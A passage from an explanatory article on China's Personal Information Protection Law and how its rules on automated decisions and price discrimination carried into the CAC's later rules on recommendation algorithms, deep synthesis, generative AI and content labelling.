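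Jia's argument also fits the broad exceptions for the state, and it can explain why the law applies to officials, since the central government gains credit when it disciplines local ones. Jia's account of the government's motive is harder to prove, because a government that only wanted to reduce fraud might have passed many of the same rules. The argument also doesn't explain why the PIPL clashed with the Cybersecurity Law over vendors, or why the legislature left the old consent rule in place when it revised that law in 2025. Shi's explanation, that China was writing overlapping laws faster than it could reconcile them, accounts for both better.

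## Automated decisions, from the final privacy law to the AI rules

The PIPL draft that Creemers and colleagues translated in 2020 included an article on automated decisions about people. The legislature added a ban on price discrimination to that article before passing the law in August 2021. The CAC later put similar duties into its rules on algorithms and AI.

"Seven Major Changes in China's Finalized Personal Information Protection Law", DigiChina's article on the final text, lists the ban first. The other six changes concern children's data, transfers abroad, moving data between services, state bodies, deceased people's data, and the different duties of large and small companies. The article dates from late August 2021, judging by its references to other laws and regulations of that month. Shi wrote it with Alexa Lee, Qiheng Chen, Jamie Horsley, Kendra Schaefer, Rogier Creemers and Graham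 Webster. All seven are credited for the whole article, so it is unclear which parts Shi wrote.

### What the law left to regulators

DigiChina describes the PIPL as a framework law, which is why it is much shorter than the GDPR. Regulators and standards bodies fill in the details later, and DigiChina warned that some of them, including how the authorities would enforce the law, might not be known for months or years.

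The new right to data portability, for example, lets people ask a company to transfer their personal information to another company, but only under conditions that the CAC sets. If someone wants to move her chat history to a competing messaging app, the history also contains her friends' messages, and the first app might supply it in a format that the second cannot read. The law does not resolve either problem. It also allows regulators to write special rules for "small-scale" handlers but does not define the term.

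The final law also treats information about children under 14 as sensitive, so a company needs a specific purpose and strict protection as well as a guardian's consent. Relatives can now use a dead person's data rights only for their own lawful and legitimate interests, unless the person made other arrangements before dying.

### From a complaint channel to a pricing ban

In 2018 the Personal Information Security Specification had only a modest rule on automated decisions, in section 7.10. If a company relied entirely on software for a decision that significantly affected someone's rights, such as setting a loan limit or screening job applicants, it had to give that person a way to complain, but it did not have to explain the decision.

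Under Article 23 of the CAC's 2019 draft Data Security Management Measures, companies that used personal data and algorithms to choose someone's news or adverts would have had to label the results as targeted and let the person turn targeting off. Article 24 would have required a label on news, posts and comments written by software. Both ideas returned in later rules.

Article 25 of the PIPL draft went further than the Specification. It required companies to make automated decisions transparent and ensure that the results were fair and reasonable. Under the draft, people who believed such a decision had a major influence on their rights could demand an explanation and refuse to let software alone decide. Companies using automated decisions for marketing or to push content would also have to offer an option that did not target personal characteristics.

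These rules became Article 24 of the final law. The right to an explanation now depends on whether the decision has a major influence, rather than on whether the person believes it does, which gives companies more room to refuse. But opting out must now be "convenient", and companies may not engage in "unreasonable differential treatment of individuals in trading conditions", including prices.

The pricing ban addressed public concern about 大数据杀熟, which DigiChina translates as "big data swindling". The Chinese phrase refers especially to exploiting regular customers. In the weeks before the PIPL passed, the market regulator had proposed two rules against the practice, one on unfair online competition and one on penalties for pricing offences. DigiChina noted that the PIPL gave these efforts greater legal authority.

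### Two fares for the same journey

Suppose Ms Chen and Mr Zhao are outside the same station and ask a ride-hailing app for the same journey. Chen uses the app every week on an expensive phone, and sees a fare of 48 yuan. Zhao has just installed it, and sees a fare of 40 yuan. Whether the company has broken Article 24 depends on why the fares differ:

| Reason for the difference | Likely result under Article 24 |
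|---|---|
| Chen asked three minutes later, when fewer cars were free | Probably lawful, because the software did not assess Chen herself |
| Zhao got a discount for new customers | Probably lawful if the offer is open and temporary |
| The software estimated from Chen's past trips and phone that she would pay more | Probably banned |

The first answer follows from the law's definition of automated decision-making, under which a program must analyse or assess a person's behaviour, interests or financial, health, credit or other status. The second is less certain because the law does not define "unreasonable". Under China's February 2021 antitrust guidelines for online platforms, a promotion for new users can justify different treatment if it lasts for a reasonable period, but that part of the guidelines covers only dominant companies.

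Paul Triolo, who wrote the 2018 foreword with Shi and Sacks, said in DigiChina's *Experts Examine China’s Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021) that the third kind of pricing had raised prices for people who had bought the same product before, used high-end phones or had a transaction history that suggested a large budget.

Chen would find it hard to learn which reason applied to her. The pricing ban applies however small the loss, but she has a right to an explanation only if the decision has a major influence on her rights, and the company could argue that 8 yuan is too little. If she overpaid by that amount on 200 trips a year, she would lose 1,600 yuan and have a stronger case, but she would first have to discover the pattern.

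In the DigiChina article, Shi and her co-authors saw a similar problem for regulators, who might lack the technical capacity to police source code. Customers who had used prominent ride-hailing and travel platforms accused them of price discrimination, but did not base the accusations on any code written to discriminate.

There may be no such code to find. A company can train a model to maximise revenue, and the model can learn that people with expensive phones accept higher fares, even if no programmer wrote a rule about phones. Testing the results would probably be easier. A regulator could request the same journey at the same moment from accounts that differ only in their history, then require the company to explain any difference in price. Article 24 seems to allow this approach because it bans unfair treatment regardless of how the software produces it.

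The best-known penalties since then do not show whether regulators can prove price discrimination. In July 2022 the authorities fined Didi 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) for cybersecurity and data breaches, including illegally collecting facial information, according to Caixin Global's *Four Chinese laws that can help people protect their personal information* (2022). The CAC fined the academic database CNKI 50 million yuan in September 2023. The alleged offences listed in Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) include collecting too much personal information and keeping it too long, but not unfair pricing.

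Regulators have continued to treat big data swindling as a problem. In November 2024 the CAC and three other agencies made it one of the targets of a campaign on platform algorithms. The campaign shows that the issue is a priority, but not how often investigators can prove a case.

### Recommendation algorithms

DigiChina also translated several of the CAC's rules on algorithms and AI, but Shi has no confirmed credit on those translations. Her DigiChina profile shows the tag "algorithmic governance", but this is one of the site-wide filters, which also include "semiconductors" and "military-civil fusion". Her clearest contributions to the subject are co-translating the PIPL draft, including Article 25, and co-writing the article on the final law, which discusses the pricing ban. The later rules cite the PIPL as a legal basis and repeat some of its duties, which connects them to texts she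 worked on but is not evidence of her views on the later rules.

*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) translates the first of these rules, which took effect on 1 March 2022. The provisions cover personalised feeds, search results, generated content and software that assigns work, among other things. Many of the duties towards users come from the PIPL or are similar to duties in it. Companies must let users turn off targeting, explain algorithms that have a major influence on users' rights, and avoid unreasonable differences in price. They must also provide a complaint channel, as under the Specification, but for users of algorithmic services generally.

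The rules introduced a requirement for platforms that assign jobs by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest. When the draft came out in August 2021, Creemers linked this to Chinese media coverage of food delivery drivers' difficulties. He also pointed out that the rules did not cover the government's own algorithms.

The other major addition was algorithm filing. Companies whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file details with the CAC within 10 working days of launch. The details include the type of algorithm, where the company uses it and the company's own assessment of it. The CAC then has 30 working days to register the filing if the documents are complete, so a filing number on an app does not mean that the CAC has found the algorithm fair.

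A separate provision lets the CAC and other agencies assess an algorithm's security and require the company to provide technical support and data. This could give investigators more evidence about Chen's fare than screenshots would.

Helen Toner, then director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubted that some of the user rights would work in practice. The draft let users control the tags that an app uses to target them, and the final rules still let users choose or delete tags. She argued in DigiChina that explicit tags are only a small part of how Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, selects videos. Its algorithm also uses details such as which videos people watch and for how long. She thought users' only real option would probably be to turn off personalisation entirely, which few would want to do.

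The final rules were weaker than the draft in one respect. Toner and colleagues note that the draft had barred "discriminatory or biased user tags", but the final version bars only tags made from unlawful or harmful keywords. A tag such as "low income" may therefore be lawful in itself, but using it to set unreasonable prices would be unlawful.

Creemers had also criticised the draft's maximum fine of 30,000 yuan as minimal for companies with billions in turnover, and expected such limits to rise. The final rules set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for breaches such as failing to file. They leave unfair pricing to other laws. Under the PIPL, the maximum fine for a serious offence is 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

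Article 12 encourages companies to use 内容去重, which means removing duplicates so that users do not keep seeing the same content. DigiChina translated the phrase as "content de-weighting", which is misleading because it could mean pushing some material down the rankings.

### Synthetic media

Creemers (2022) translated the CAC's next set of draft rules, the *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*. "Deep synthesis" means using software to generate or alter text, sound, images, video or virtual scenes. The draft appeared in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release, and already covered question-and-answer dialogue. The final version took effect on 10 January 2023.

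These rules revived the 2019 proposal to label machine-written text and extended it to synthetic voices, faces and virtual scenes. Companies would also have to mark content made with their services so they could trace it, without interfering with ordinary use. They would have to verify users' identities before letting them publish, and assess the security of tools that edit faces or voices.

The draft also applied the PIPL's separate consent requirement to people whose faces or voices are edited. DigiChina's English version appears to require the company providing the tool to get this consent. In the Chinese text, the company must prompt its users to notify the person and get consent. For example, if someone uses a face-swapping app to put a colleague into a film scene, the user should ask the colleague, and the app's owner should remind the user to do so. An owner relying on the English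 version could think it had to contact everyone in every uploaded picture.

DigiChina refers readers to China Law Translate, a separate translation project, for the final version. AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* reproduces that translation.

### Generative AI

The CAC released draft rules on generative AI in April 2023. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated them as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. This is Seaton Huang, not Yehan Huang, who worked with Shi on the interview with Zhou.

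The draft held companies that offer generative AI services responsible as producers of the output. If a service involved personal information, the company would also have the legal duties of a personal information handler. These duties also applied to companies that let other businesses build products on their models. A chatbot company could therefore have to follow PIPL rules such as those on consent and deletion.

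Companies also became responsible for the legality of their training data. If the data included personal information, they would need consent or another legal basis to use it. A developer training a model on its customer service chats, for example, would need such a basis. For posts that people had already made public, it might be able to rely on the PIPL's allowance for reasonable use.

Other requirements went well beyond the PIPL. Generated content would have to be "true and accurate". If a model produced prohibited content, the company would have three months to retrain it or take similar steps to prevent a repeat. The company would also have to submit a security assessment before offering the service to the public, and mark images and videos under the deep synthesis rules.

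The CAC and six other agencies issued the final Interim Measures on 10 July 2023, and the Measures took effect on 15 August. Guarini Global Law & Tech, a research programme at New York University, found that the CAC had a less prominent role in the final version. The agencies also clarified which services the Measures cover and gave users responsibilities.

The accuracy requirements became more realistic. The draft had required companies to ensure that training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse, which would be very hard for a model trained on a large part of the internet. The final version requires companies to take effective measures to improve the data's quality, and to make generated content more accurate and reliable. It does not require every answer to be true.

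Article 1 still cites the PIPL as one of its legal bases. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* shows that the agencies added the Law on Progress of Science and Technology to the draft's list. The addition fits the final text's softer approach, though the draft also listed the healthy development of AI among its aims.

### Labels and later changes

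Separate measures on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. They build on the deep synthesis rules by requiring labels that people can see or hear and hidden labels in a file's metadata, which describes the file's origin and contents.

The main new duty is for platforms that distribute content. When someone uploads a synthetic video to a social media app, the app must check the metadata and, if the metadata identifies the video as AI-generated, tell viewers. If the metadata doesn't show this but the uploader declares that the video is AI-generated, the app must label it as possibly AI-generated. If the uploader declares nothing but the app detects signs of AI generation, it must label the video as suspected AI-generated content. Platforms therefore have to check content made with other companies' AI tools as well as their own.

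Asia Growth Partners' *Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions* traces the algorithm filing requirements in the later deep synthesis, generative AI and labelling rules back to the 2022 rules.

The Cybersecurity Law, one of China's three main data laws, has included an article on AI since its amendments took effect in January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical standards and strengthening safety supervision. It does not set detailed duties for companies, and the higher penalties elsewhere in the law may affect them more. IAPP's *China's Cybersecurity Law amendments introduce AI provisions* reports maximum fines of 10 million yuan for companies and 1 million yuan for the individuals responsible, ten times the previous level.

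Financial regulators have also set stricter AI rules for their own industry. According to IAPP's *China rolls out new AI governance, data protection measures*, these include approval from a risk control committee for high-risk uses and a ban on using personal information as training data. The 2023 generative AI rules allow such training with consent or another legal basis, so a bank may be unable to train on data that a developer in another industry could lawfully use.

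The IAPP also describes a draft law against online violence, which would prohibit using deepfakes or profile-based content targeting to attack people online. The CAC's rules already cover both technologies, but the draft would be China's first national law specifically on online violence. If the legislature passes it, these prohibitions would have the same legal rank as the PIPL.
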